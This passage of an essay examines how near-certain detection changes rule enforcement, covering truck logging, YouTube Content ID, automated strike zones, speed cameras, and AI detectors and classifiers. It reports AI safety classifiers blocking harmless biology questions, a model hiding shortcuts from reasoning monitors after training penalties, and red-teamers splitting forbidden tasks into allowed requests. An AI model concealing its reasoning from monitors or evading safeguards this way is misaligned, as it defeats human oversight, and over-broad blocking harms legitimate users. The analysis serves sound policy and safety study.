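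Violations roughly halved, and the rate then stayed at about 5 or 6 per cent. Scott and colleagues suggest that some drivers still find it worth breaking the limits because inspectors check any one driver so rarely. The devices made inspectors much better at judging the trucks they stopped, by giving them better evidence, but hardly any better at noticing violations, since they didn't help inspectors stop more trucks.

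The improvement seems to have lasted. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) covers 1,365 carriers with at least 100 trucks. Their hours violations declined substantially between 2009 and 2022, partly because of the mandate.

Better records also helped drivers who had done nothing dangerous. Before electronic logging devices, the great majority of citations under the driving-hours rules were for mistakes in filling in the log. Lockridge (2022) reports in *ELD Mandate* that these citations have virtually disappeared.

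But crashes, the reason for the mandate, did not fall. The table compares weekly averages for roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018.

| Change from 2017 to 2018 | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with two to six trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Up 11.6% | Up by roughly the same | Slightly down, perhaps by chance |
| Unsafe driving violations | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |

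Unsafe driving here includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. The University of Arkansas gives a smaller rise, 26 per cent, for single-truck carriers. Scott and colleagues allowed for freight volumes and new carriers. They are fairly confident that small carriers' crashes did not fall, but less sure that they rose.

Their explanation is that drivers rushed. Most are paid according to how much they haul, so a driver who can no longer secretly work an extra hour loses income unless he covers the same ground faster. Balthrop told a trucking podcast that a device showing 20 minutes left gives a driver every incentive to hurry. The pressure is greater on small carriers. A large carrier can leave an empty trailer at a warehouse and drive away with a full one, but an owner-operator with a single trailer has to wait while the warehouse loads it, which uses up his permitted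 hours.

Criminologists call this offence displacement, meaning that people who can't commit one violation commit another. The change may have been for the worse, because research links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue. An enforcer with a short list of banned acts could have the same problem, because if it makes one dangerous act impossible, some people will turn to others that aren't on the list.

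Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding about unsafe driving. He told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry had gone down dramatically in the eight months after strict enforcement began, compared with the eight months before. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

Both could be right, because large fleets account for so much of the industry total that it can fall while small carriers get worse. Bryan's comparison is also weaker. It compares August to March with April to November, so the seasons differ, and its "before" period includes more than three months when the mandate already applied. Both sides counted the violations officials recorded and did not measure how fast trucks were going.

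Bryan thought drivers had slowed down because logging devices often come with systems that report a truck's speed to its owner. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* treats the same fact as a warning. The federal rule never required trucking companies to buy more than a device that records hours, but many used the device to monitor much more. Similarly, if a government ordered everyone to carry a phone that could make calls, it would in practice be ordering them to carry a smartphone, because almost every phone on sale also has a camera and tracks its location.

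Penalties did not become milder. When strict enforcement began, the authorities increased the penalties for driving without a device.

The regulator did loosen the rule. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) says that the arrival of the devices, and their ability to increase compliance, "prompted numerous requests" for more flexibility from members of Congress and others, and that the agency began the revision in response. The timing is consistent with this account. An association of owner-operators petitioned for changes on 13 February 2018, eight weeks after the mandate took effect. The agency asked for public comments that August, and the new rule came into force on 29 September 2020.

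It made four changes:

- Drivers on local routes who qualify for simpler rules may be on duty for 14 hours instead of 12, and may work within 150 air miles of base instead of 100.
- In bad weather or unexpected traffic, drivers may finish driving up to two hours later than usual.
- Drivers must take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving, instead of eight hours on duty, and other work now counts as a break from driving.
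- Drivers may split their 10 hours off into a period of at least seven hours in the truck's sleeping berth and another of at least two hours, and neither counts towards the 14-hour limit.

The last change helps the driver at the warehouse. If she comes on duty at 6 a.m., she normally has to stop driving by 8 p.m., even if she spends three hours off duty waiting for her load. Under the new rule, if she later spends seven hours in the berth, those three hours don't count, and she can drive until 11 p.m. without falsifying her log, as she would have had to do before.

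The agency legalised only some of what drivers had been doing illegally when they kept paper logs. It gave them back some freedom to arrange their hours but kept the 11-hour limit on driving. It also dropped a proposal to let any driver stop the 14-hour clock once a shift for up to three hours, although the owner-operators had asked for something close to it.

By the regulator's own account, strict logging was therefore a cause of the loosening, though perhaps not a sufficient one. The agency was also under an executive order to reduce the cost of regulation, and it estimated that the new rule would save carriers about $275 million a year. A different administration might have refused the same requests. The pressure to change the rule came from people who had just lost the ability to violate it, although some legal scholars argue that law needs violations to change.

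### Music on YouTube

If someone puts a pop song in a video without permission, the song's owners can have the video taken down. Before 2007 they had to find it themselves. That year YouTube, facing a $1 billion lawsuit from the media company Viacom, launched Content ID, which does the searching for them. An owner supplies a reference recording, and software compares every upload with it. When the software finds a match, it blocks the video, collects its advertising revenue for the owner or only tracks its audience, depending on what the owner chose in advance.

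According to YouTube's latest transparency report, as covered in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. These claims made up 99.48 per cent of all copyright actions on the site and came from only 4,454 rights holders. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* puts the share of claims that people made by hand at 0.31 per cent. Software made the rest.

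People kept using other people's music after detection became nearly complete, but rights holders who would once have demanded a removal now usually leave the video up and collect the advertising revenue. In 2025 they chose to do this for over 90 per cent of claimed videos, and by the end of 2024 the system had paid them more than $12 billion.

This case fits the prediction of milder penalties better than the others here. A claim costs the uploader the revenue from one video. It is not a copyright strike, which is a formal mark against an account, and YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* notes that it usually doesn't affect the rest of the channel. A couple who put a famous song in their wedding video and never expected to earn money from it lose nothing. Using the song this way used to be a tolerated violation and is now close to a purchase, paid for with any revenue from the video.

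But rights holders allowed the videos because they could earn more from them than from removing them. Copyright law didn't change, and no lawmaker decided that surer detection called for more lenient treatment. Rights holders could make this choice because they were the ones harmed. Nobody could sell permission to release a plague in the same way, because the harm would fall on other people.

The system's mistakes are harder to count. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims in 2025, or 0.51 per cent, and won 67.42 per cent of those disputes. That is about 8.7 million successful disputes, or one for every 290 claims. None of these figures is an error rate. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the claimant doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days, so some uploaders must have won disputes they deserved to lose. Many others never dispute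 a wrong claim.

In the preliminary draft *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading a variety of recordings and compositions and comparing its response with each work's copyright status. The software was generally good at recognising music, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because the ownership records were incomplete or unverified. For instance, YouTube doesn't ask rights holders when a copyright expires, so a claim can remain active after the copyright has ended. The software also flagged about 90 per cent of works from major labels but only about half of the others.

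These uploads were not a random sample of YouTube videos, so "nearly half" can't be applied to the 2.5 billion claims. The result does show that an enforcer can recognise almost every tune correctly and still punish the wrong people, because it relies on powerful parties' claims about their rights. More computing power would not correct a false entry in the database unless the enforcer also checked who owned what.

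Even if many Content ID claims are wrong, people may dispute so few because the penalty is mild. Uploaders appeal 9.9 per cent of the removal requests made through YouTube's web form, nearly 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. Worse accusations must explain part of the gap, since YouTube suspected false claims of ownership in more than 6 per cent of web-form requests. But people probably also fight harder to keep a video up than to keep its advertising revenue. Mild penalties can therefore let errors survive, because hardly anyone thinks they are worth correcting.

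Contesting a claim is also risky. If an uploader keeps appealing, the rights holder can maintain the claim only by filing a formal removal request. If the request succeeds, the uploader loses the video and gets a copyright strike. Even an uploader who is fairly sure of being in the right may therefore prefer to give up the revenue, which is a smaller penalty.

The EFF, a digital rights group, adds that users lack the time and money to lobby YouTube, and that threatening to leave is little use because there is no comparable site. A video maker whose recording of Bach draws a mistaken copyright claim can file a dispute, but has nothing like the truckers' association and allies in Congress.

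### Baseball's strike zone

In baseball, a pitch that the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it crosses the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it misses. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Until 2026, the umpire's call, made by eye, was final in Major League Baseball.

The written rule defined the strike zone precisely, but umpires never quite called the zone it described. *Snyder's Soapbox* quotes the rule book, which put the top of the zone at the midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of his trousers, and the bottom at the hollow beneath the kneecap. Athol Daily News reported in 2023 that umpires usually didn't call strikes on pitches that only clipped the zone's front bottom edge or its back top edge, so the zone they called was closer to an oval. They were also more lenient on doubtful pitches when the batter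 already had two strikes and a third would end his turn.

The league saw how the written rule worked without these adjustments when it began testing automated calls in lower leagues. According to Baseball America's *Following the Rules*, every attempt to match the rule book frustrated batters, pitchers, umpires and fans. Curveballs that bounced in the dirt could count as strikes because they had passed through a corner of the zone on the way down. People had been content with the rule because nobody applied it literally, so critics of complete enforcement would predict this frustration.

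The league responded by changing the rule. It tried a flat zone at the front of the plate, then a three-dimensional one, and finally chose a flat rectangle across the middle of the plate. It also adjusted the zone's height, and at one stage lowered the top from 56 to 51 per cent of the batter's height. Joe Martinez, a league official and former pitcher, told AARP that the strike zone was probably the hardest question in the test. In the version that reached the major leagues, the zone is 17 inches wide and runs from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height. Defector's *What Is a Strike* reports that the league had every player independently measured, and that some were shorter than their listed heights.

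The league also decided not to enforce the new rule completely, although it had the equipment to do so. In a 2023 survey of players and coaches in the top minor league, only 16 per cent wanted the machine to make every call and 24 per cent wanted umpires alone. The other 60 per cent preferred a mixture of the two, which the league adopted in 2026. The umpire makes the call, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the machine upholds the umpire.

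Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges in the first full season of ABS, or 4.35 a game, and that the machine overturned 5,686 calls. Catchers were right 59 per cent of the time, batters 49 per cent and pitchers 40 per cent. Players challenge only the calls they think are mistaken, so the share overturned is not the umpires' error rate across all calls.

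Four or five challenges a game were enough to change how umpires called strikes. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* compared the pitches that umpires called in the opening weeks of 2025 and 2026. For a batter six feet tall, the area in which a pitch was more likely than not to be called a strike shrank from about 454 square inches to 439. Umpires called fastballs just above the new upper limit strikes 54.3 per cent of the time in 2025 and 40.8 per cent of the time in 2026.

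FanGraphs then restored the umpire's original call wherever it had been overturned, and the result hardly changed, so the machine's corrections accounted for almost none of the shrinkage. Most of it came from umpires changing how they called pitches, including the great majority that nobody challenged. But the league introduced the new definition and the challenges together, so we can't tell how much umpires were following the new rule and how much they were trying to avoid public correction.

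Umpires also used to be lenient toward batters with two strikes by calling a smaller strike zone, but that difference is disappearing. With no strikes, the zone was 8 per cent smaller than in 2025, but with two strikes it was only 1 per cent smaller. FanGraphs is confident that the effect exists but not about its size, because it had few suitable pitches to measure. The MLB Players Association had warned its members that the automated zone would be the same whatever the count. No rule had ever granted batters this leniency, so the league had no written provision to carry over when it drew up the new rule.

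Players also adapted. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found that batters were swinging less often, perhaps because they were concentrating on the strike zone. Houston manager Joe Espada said the system had made batters more selective and forced pitchers to throw more pitches in the zone. If batters had been swinging at bad pitches for fear of a wrong call, those swings were a buffer against umpires' mistakes, and more accurate calls let batters give it up. That would be a very small example of the effect the optimists describe, but so much else was changing that the swing rate is only weak evidence for it.

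Fans still disagree about how exact the enforcement should be. Some object to overturning an important call because a pitch missed by a tenth of an inch. Snyder replies that the zone is a boundary and a pitch either touches it or doesn't. The penalty stayed the same, so a pitch that touches the zone by a tenth of an inch counts as much as a strike down the middle.

### Camera fines and police fines

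Speed cameras allow a more direct test of whether surer detection leads to lower penalties, because police officers and cameras enforce the same limits at the same time. A driver who speeds past a working camera is almost certain to be caught, but would usually get away with it at the same spot on a day without one. By the formula *f* = *h*/*p*, the fine from a camera should be much smaller than the fine from an officer.

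When New York City began using speed cameras in 2013, the state set the fine at $50, with no points on the driver's licence. A driver ticketed by an officer for going between 11 and 30 miles an hour over the limit faced a fine of $90 to $300, plus a surcharge and licence points. In England, by contrast, the standard fixed penalty is £100 and three points, whether an officer or a camera detects the offence.

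The New York discount probably has little to do with the theory of deterrence. The camera photographs a number plate, so the state fines the car's owner, who may not have been driving. Putting points on the owner's licence would be hard to justify if someone else was driving. The lower penalty makes up for the camera being worse than an officer at identifying the offender, even though it is better at noticing the offence. The amounts don't fit the formula either. If $50 is the right fine when detection is certain, $300 is right only if the police catch one speeding driver in six, and they surely catch far fewer.

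Cameras do not always lead to milder penalties. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* examined a reform that raised speeding fines in a system that already relied on cameras. France reduced its penalties, but only for trivial offences. Since January 2024, drivers who exceed the limit by less than five kilometres an hour no longer lose a licence point, though they still pay the fine. A large share of the country's camera tickets had been for small excesses.

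The minor speeding that police used to tolerate mostly still goes unpunished under speed cameras. New York's cameras issue tickets only to cars travelling more than 10 miles an hour over the limit. English police forces commonly allow a margin of 10 per cent plus two miles an hour, so a driver in a 30 zone won't be ticketed below 35. Legislators and police chiefs could have had every violation punished, but they chose to keep the old leeway. Drivers who look up the margin can now be more certain of the real limit than when it depended on an officer's mood.

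Many drivers brake for a speed camera and speed up again after it, so compliance can be close to complete for a hundred metres near the camera even if it has changed little elsewhere.

### Where a superintelligent enforcer would differ

Except on YouTube, people subject to the rule could put real pressure on the people who wrote it. Truckers wrote to Congress, and ballplayers complained to a league that needed them. The rule-makers could also experiment safely. Baseball spent several seasons trying out strike zones, and a bad one only annoyed people at minor-league games. Nobody could safely find the right boundary for plague research by trying one that was too loose. The designers of an enforcer against catastrophes might also make its list difficult to amend, so that no government could misuse it, but then a petition eight weeks later would achieve nothing.

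People in these cases could also leave, though they had to give something up, whereas nobody could leave a singleton. A trucker can take another job, or drive a truck with an engine from before 2000, which the mandate exempts. A motorist can take the train. YouTube's users can stop uploading, though this does them little good. Leaving protects the person who goes and gives rule-makers a reason to listen to those who stay.

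The stakes were also low compared with prison or the end of a career. Truckers had the most to lose, since their income and sometimes their lives were involved, and their response was the most harmful. People facing a far more powerful enforcer may not adapt as calmly as baseball players have.

All four rules also concern things that a machine can measure, such as hours, inches, melodies and miles an hour. Even so, the league struggled to define the strike zone, and Content ID makes mistakes about ownership, which can't be determined from sound. By contrast, whether a laboratory is preparing a weapon depends on its purpose as well as on the materials it holds.

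The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody counted the people who became needlessly cautious, such as truckers who now turn down a lawful load because a delay might push them over the limit, or musicians who never upload their own recording of an old piece because they expect a false claim. Researchers instead counted violations, crashes, claims and called strikes, all of which leave a record.

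## Measured accuracy of AI systems that detect and judge violations

Unlike the machines in those cases, an enforcer meant to prevent catastrophes would need to find one person among billions, tell a vaccine project from a weapons project, and perhaps forecast what somebody will do next year. AI systems already attempt each of these tasks and are much better at some than at others.

### A face match and five months in jail

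On 14 July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud, though she had never been to the state. The Jerusalem Post reports that Clearview AI's facial recognition software had linked her to the case. Vagle recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that she was jailed in Tennessee until October and then in Fargo until 24 December. She had proof that she was in Tennessee when the frauds took place. Prosecutors dropped the charges "without prejudice", so they can bring them again.

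MPR News' *Fargo crime suspect says AI face recognition software failed* (2026) reported that the police at first maintained the arrest was based on more than the match. Less than a week later, the police chief apologised for mistakes. The match came from a nearby department's software, not the state database, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

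Face recognition is very accurate under good conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests commercial algorithms, reported in 2018 that the best ones, given a good portrait of someone in a database of 12 million people, failed to find that person less than 0.2 per cent of the time, and algorithms have improved since. The 2018 figure doesn't cover searches where the culprit isn't in the database or the picture is a blurred still from a bank camera. The software can still return a best match in those cases, because it ranks faces by resemblance.

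Vagle writes that the software used in the Lipps case sorts through billions of photographs. If such a program wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in a million, a search through 3 billion photographs would turn up about 3,000 strangers. A bigger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains closer lookalikes.

The failure to check the match did much more harm than the match itself. The manufacturer said that trained officers must corroborate a match independently, and a few phone calls might have established where Lipps was that day. Vagle argues that people tend to let such software replace their own judgment. If so, the problem could get worse as the software becomes more accurate, because officers would have less reason to check its matches.

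The ACLU of Georgia lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a facial recognition match. To calculate an error rate, we would also need to know how many searches the police ran and how many wrongful arrests never came to light.

### Blocked requests to an AI model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, already runs a system similar to the proposed enforcer, though only for its own customers. The system checks all their requests for signs of a few dangerous activities, and it mostly blocks requests instead of punishing anyone.

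When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran separate AI systems, called classifiers, alongside the model to look for misuse. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus, answered it instead, and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken redirections, and it is an average across all users, from those who never mention biology to those who work mainly on it.

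*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, gives an idea of what biologists faced. The tester put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
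| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus, which the tester used for comparison, answered all 120. (School biology did worse than virology, but with 15 questions each that could be chance.)

Anthropic had expected this. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked, because a single misuse could be catastrophic and better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the range of probably harmless requests that are blocked a "safety margin". In the economic models, cautious people choose how far to stay from the limit. Here the enforcer sets that distance, and a user who is willing to take a risk can't choose a smaller one.

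The size of the margin depends partly on which error the designers choose to tolerate. An earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had the narrower target of catching as much misuse as possible without exceeding a set rate of false alarms. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

Outside pressure pushed Anthropic toward more blocking. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic found that much weaker models could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls at the end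 of June. An enforcer in Anthropic's position has good reason to err on the side of blocking, since the missed violation took the product off the market for more than two weeks, while the blocked giraffe question only annoyed a user.

Mistaken blocks then fell quickly. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, retrained it, and cut biology-related diversions by about 85 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1 in September. Both figures measure the drop in interventions, not the share of remaining interventions that are mistakes.

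Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers caught essentially every harmful example in a test of hacking requests and blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than before. The classifiers still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin around a model that was better at hacking. The greater danger of more capable models can offset the narrower margin that better classifiers allow, so users of the most capable models may not gain much freedom.

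The November model, Fable 5.2, still has what Anthropic calls strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the blocks as "intentionally broad" and advises against using the Fable models for professional biology or drug development. Text the user never typed, such as a search result or a file, can also trigger a block, so people can't always avoid one by being careful.

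Even a classifier with no false positives would block some lawful work. Anthropic intends to block "high-risk dual use", which includes the break-in tests that companies hire security firms to carry out. A classifier that blocks these tests is correctly applying a broad rule, so the block doesn't count as a false positive.

The penalty is mild, because a less capable model answers most blocked requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea of what users lose. On a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6 per cent for tasks diverted to Opus, though the two sets of tasks may not have been equally hard. Anthropic also charges for some requests it blocks before giving any answer, to deter organised attacks on its safeguards. It charges in the categories where false positives are rarest, which fits the economists' point that a penalty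 does less damage when few innocent people pay it.

These figures show where enforcement is likely to deter legitimate work, but they don't count people, such as biologists, who have already stopped asking. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Hidden enforcement could have an even wider effect. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for its restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models and agreed to make them visible. While the restrictions were hidden, anyone doing that kind of work could suspect that they were behind any poor answer.

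### Eight million false alarms

An error rate that is tolerable in a chatbot can be disastrous when an enforcer is looking for something very rare. Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and that a detector correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of the plotters and 99.9 per cent of everyone else. It flags about 799 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so a flagged person has about one chance in 10,000 of being a plotter.

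In general, if *b* is the share of plotters in the population, *t* the share of plotters the detector flags and *e* the share of innocent people it flags, the chance that a flagged person is guilty is

*bt* / [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*e*].

Because *b* is one in ten million here, almost everything depends on *e*.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Plotters flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
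|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 799 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 799 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 799 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 799 | 99 in 100 |

The detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in ten million to flag as many plotters as innocent people. The 0.38 per cent increase in refusals is 38,000 times that rate. The comparison is loose because the refusal figure is based on conversations rather than people, and some of the refusals may have been justified.

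The false-alarm rate also has to account for every check the detector makes. If the detector reassessed all 8 billion people daily and wrongly flagged one in ten million each time, it would produce 800 false alarms a day, or 292,000 a year.

One remedy is to recheck everyone the first detector flags. A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the number of innocent people flagged to about 8,000, and a third would reduce it to eight, while still flagging nearly all the plotters. But this works only if the detectors make unrelated mistakes. A biologist who sets off the first because she orders pathogen cultures will probably set off the second for the same reason. Lipps's alibi would have been a good second check because it didn't depend on what she looked like.

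Showing that a detector was this good would also be hard. Even if it flagged none of 30 million people known to be innocent, a statistician could be only 95 per cent confident that its false alarm rate was below one in ten million. Measuring how many plotters it caught would be harder, because nobody has a large sample of people who have tried to destroy cities.

### Deciding legal cases

In tests of judgment, language models have sometimes followed the law more closely than human judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Both experiments varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The model followed precedent regardless of sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy but not by precedent. In *Silicon Formalism*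 (2026), Posner and Saran gave the newer GPT-5 a case that required it to decide which state's law applied. It reached the legally correct result every time, whereas judges had done so 52 per cent of the time.

Whether this counts as greater accuracy depends on why the judges departed from the law. Some may have got it wrong, while others may have bent it to reach a result they thought fair. Such leniency is one source of the grey zone, and a model that always applies the rule would remove it along with the mistakes.

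These cases were designed to have a right answer, and models have been less consistent on hard questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) drew 500 disputes from real cases and repeatedly asked three leading models which side should win, on settings meant to make answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on about a tenth of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on about half. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (Choi, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language changed with the phrasing of the question. The models in the first study are now several generations old, and their successors may be much more consistent.

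Inconsistency would undermine advance notice in particular. Suppose an enforcer would permit a borderline project 70 per cent of the time and forbid it otherwise. A biologist who asked beforehand and was told yes would still face a 30 per cent chance of the opposite verdict later, unless the first answer was binding. An operator could make most verdicts repeatable by running the model a hundred times and taking the most common verdict, but this would not protect her against a change of model. Operators can retune a classifier overnight, and it may then block conduct it allowed the day before.

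### Forecasting what one person will do

Prediction is the weakest of the abilities. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test of its kind. In it, 160 teams received data on about 4,200 American families, including thousands of facts about each child's life from birth to age nine. They used the data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. For grades and material hardship, the best entries had about a fifth less squared error than guessing the average for everybody. For the other four outcomes, they had about a twentieth less. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well.

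Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the teams had missed. Some of the causes had never been in the survey, and others were events that happened after the teams' data ended.

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) examines COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess defendants. In about 65 per cent of cases, COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Volunteers with no legal training who read a short description of each defendant did about as well, and so did a formula that used only age and the number of past convictions.

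Richer data can improve prediction. Park, Zou, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. An enforcer with Bostrom's wearable cameras would know far more about everyone than a two-hour interview reveals. But participants changed some of their answers within two weeks, and murders are much harder to predict than survey answers.

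Rare crimes are even harder to predict because there are so few past cases to learn from. An enforcer that acted on its forecasts would also prevent itself from collecting the evidence it needed to improve them. If it locks up a man because he seems likely to attack a city, nobody finds out whether he would have done it, so its mistakes look the same as its successes.

### When those watched adapt

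All these error rates were measured on people who weren't trying to defeat the particular detector being tested, or on examples that weren't designed to defeat it. A detector's accuracy can fall once people learn what it looks for.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a monitor check it for misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

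A monitor might instead read a model's internal activity, which seems harder to disguise. Anthropic already does this in Fable 5.1, where a simple detector screens the model's internal activity for signs of hacking and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. Anthropic's interpretability researchers can also translate some internal activity into text, and the company runs monitors based on such tools on its products. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's tests found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was among the best it had examined at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert tasks unnoticed. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

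Human attackers adapt deliberately. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of work. It never got a complete working attack from the model alone. In ten of the 11 possible breaches it reported, the testers had split a forbidden task into smaller defensive or educational requests, which the rules allow. A classifier can therefore judge each request correctly and still fail to detect the forbidden task.

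A detection system can become more accurate by keeping longer records of what everyone does. Anthropic, for example, now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives.

Adaptation also harms the innocent indirectly. If the 800 plotters learn to look ordinary and the detector catches only half of them, it still flags 8 million innocent people, because they didn't know they needed to change their behavior. To catch the other half, the enforcer would probably have to flag people on weaker evidence, which would cause more false alarms. Honest people may start to adapt too. Anthropic's help page tells users who have been diverted that editing their previous message often helps, so a student with a harmless question learns to make it sound less like a hacker's.

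### Errors that more intelligence could fix, and some it could not

A more intelligent enforcer would not mistake a question about giraffes for weapons research. It would have looked for the evidence of Lipps's alibi, which the police hadn't gathered before the arrest. It could probably give consistent answers to legal questions, and it might notice when a series of innocent requests added up to an attack. Ordinary people would find it hard to outwit, but other AI systems might not, depending on how capable they were.

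Intelligence is less useful when the evidence is the same for the guilty and the innocent. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Suppose 1,000 vaccine researchers and one poisoner send identical requests for help growing it. No judge, however intelligent, can tell from the request alone who the poisoner is, so it can either help all 1,001 or refuse them all.

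The enforcer needs other evidence to judge more accurately. Anthropic verifies who people are and gives approved scientists models with looser safeguards. That should help most of the 1,000, but they have to apply, and the poisoner may work at a real institute. A stronger enforcer could watch what happens in the laboratory. In both cases the enforcer becomes more accurate by learning more about people, who may fear being known that well even if it never misjudges them.

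Forecasts have a similar limit. A man who is angry enough in March to consider an attack may happen to meet someone in April who changes his mind, and no analysis of the March data can reveal that chance meeting. But an enforcer able to stop an attack at the last moment would seldom need to forecast so far ahead, because it could wait until he started to build something. Intelligence and speed might therefore do more to reduce the need for prediction than to improve predictions.

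Some legal questions have no correct answer, as the differing speeding tickets issued by the 52 programmers' software showed. A superintelligence that picked an answer and applied it consistently would be making law, so calling the result accurate would be misleading.

People respond to the accuracy they believe an enforcer has. A biologist would see too few cases in her lifetime to distinguish an enforcer that wrongly flags one person in a billion from one that wrongly flags one in 100,000. She would probably judge an enforcer by the wrongful arrests she had heard about, and even the more accurate one would produce eight of those in a world of 8 billion people.

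## Engineering prototypes for monitoring that reveals only violations

Engineers have tried to make enforcement accurate without exposing everything people do, by building checks that reveal only whether someone has broken a particular rule.

A bouncer needs to know only whether a customer is over 18, but a driving licence also shows the customer's name and address. A card that lit up green for adults would be enough. Researchers use the term structured transparency for the aim of letting people use information for one agreed purpose and no other.

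One way to reveal only violations is to have a sealed device examine everything and release only the verdict. A safer way is to design the check so that the inspector never collects any other information. Cryptographers do this with zero-knowledge proofs, in which one person convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Honest people must nearly always pass the check and cheats must nearly always fail it, or there will be mistaken convictions and acquittals.

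### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Suppose two states agree to dismantle nuclear warheads. The inspectors need to know that the warheads are real, but the owner can't let them see the design. Engineers first tried electronic devices that measured a warhead and displayed only "valid" or "invalid". Neither side could easily trust these devices, because the owner might have rigged them to pass fakes and the inspectors might have rigged them to record secrets.

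In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret at all. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out the procedure and tested it on simple objects. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead that is almost certainly genuine, such as one from a deployed missile. The owner claims that the other warheads are identical to it.
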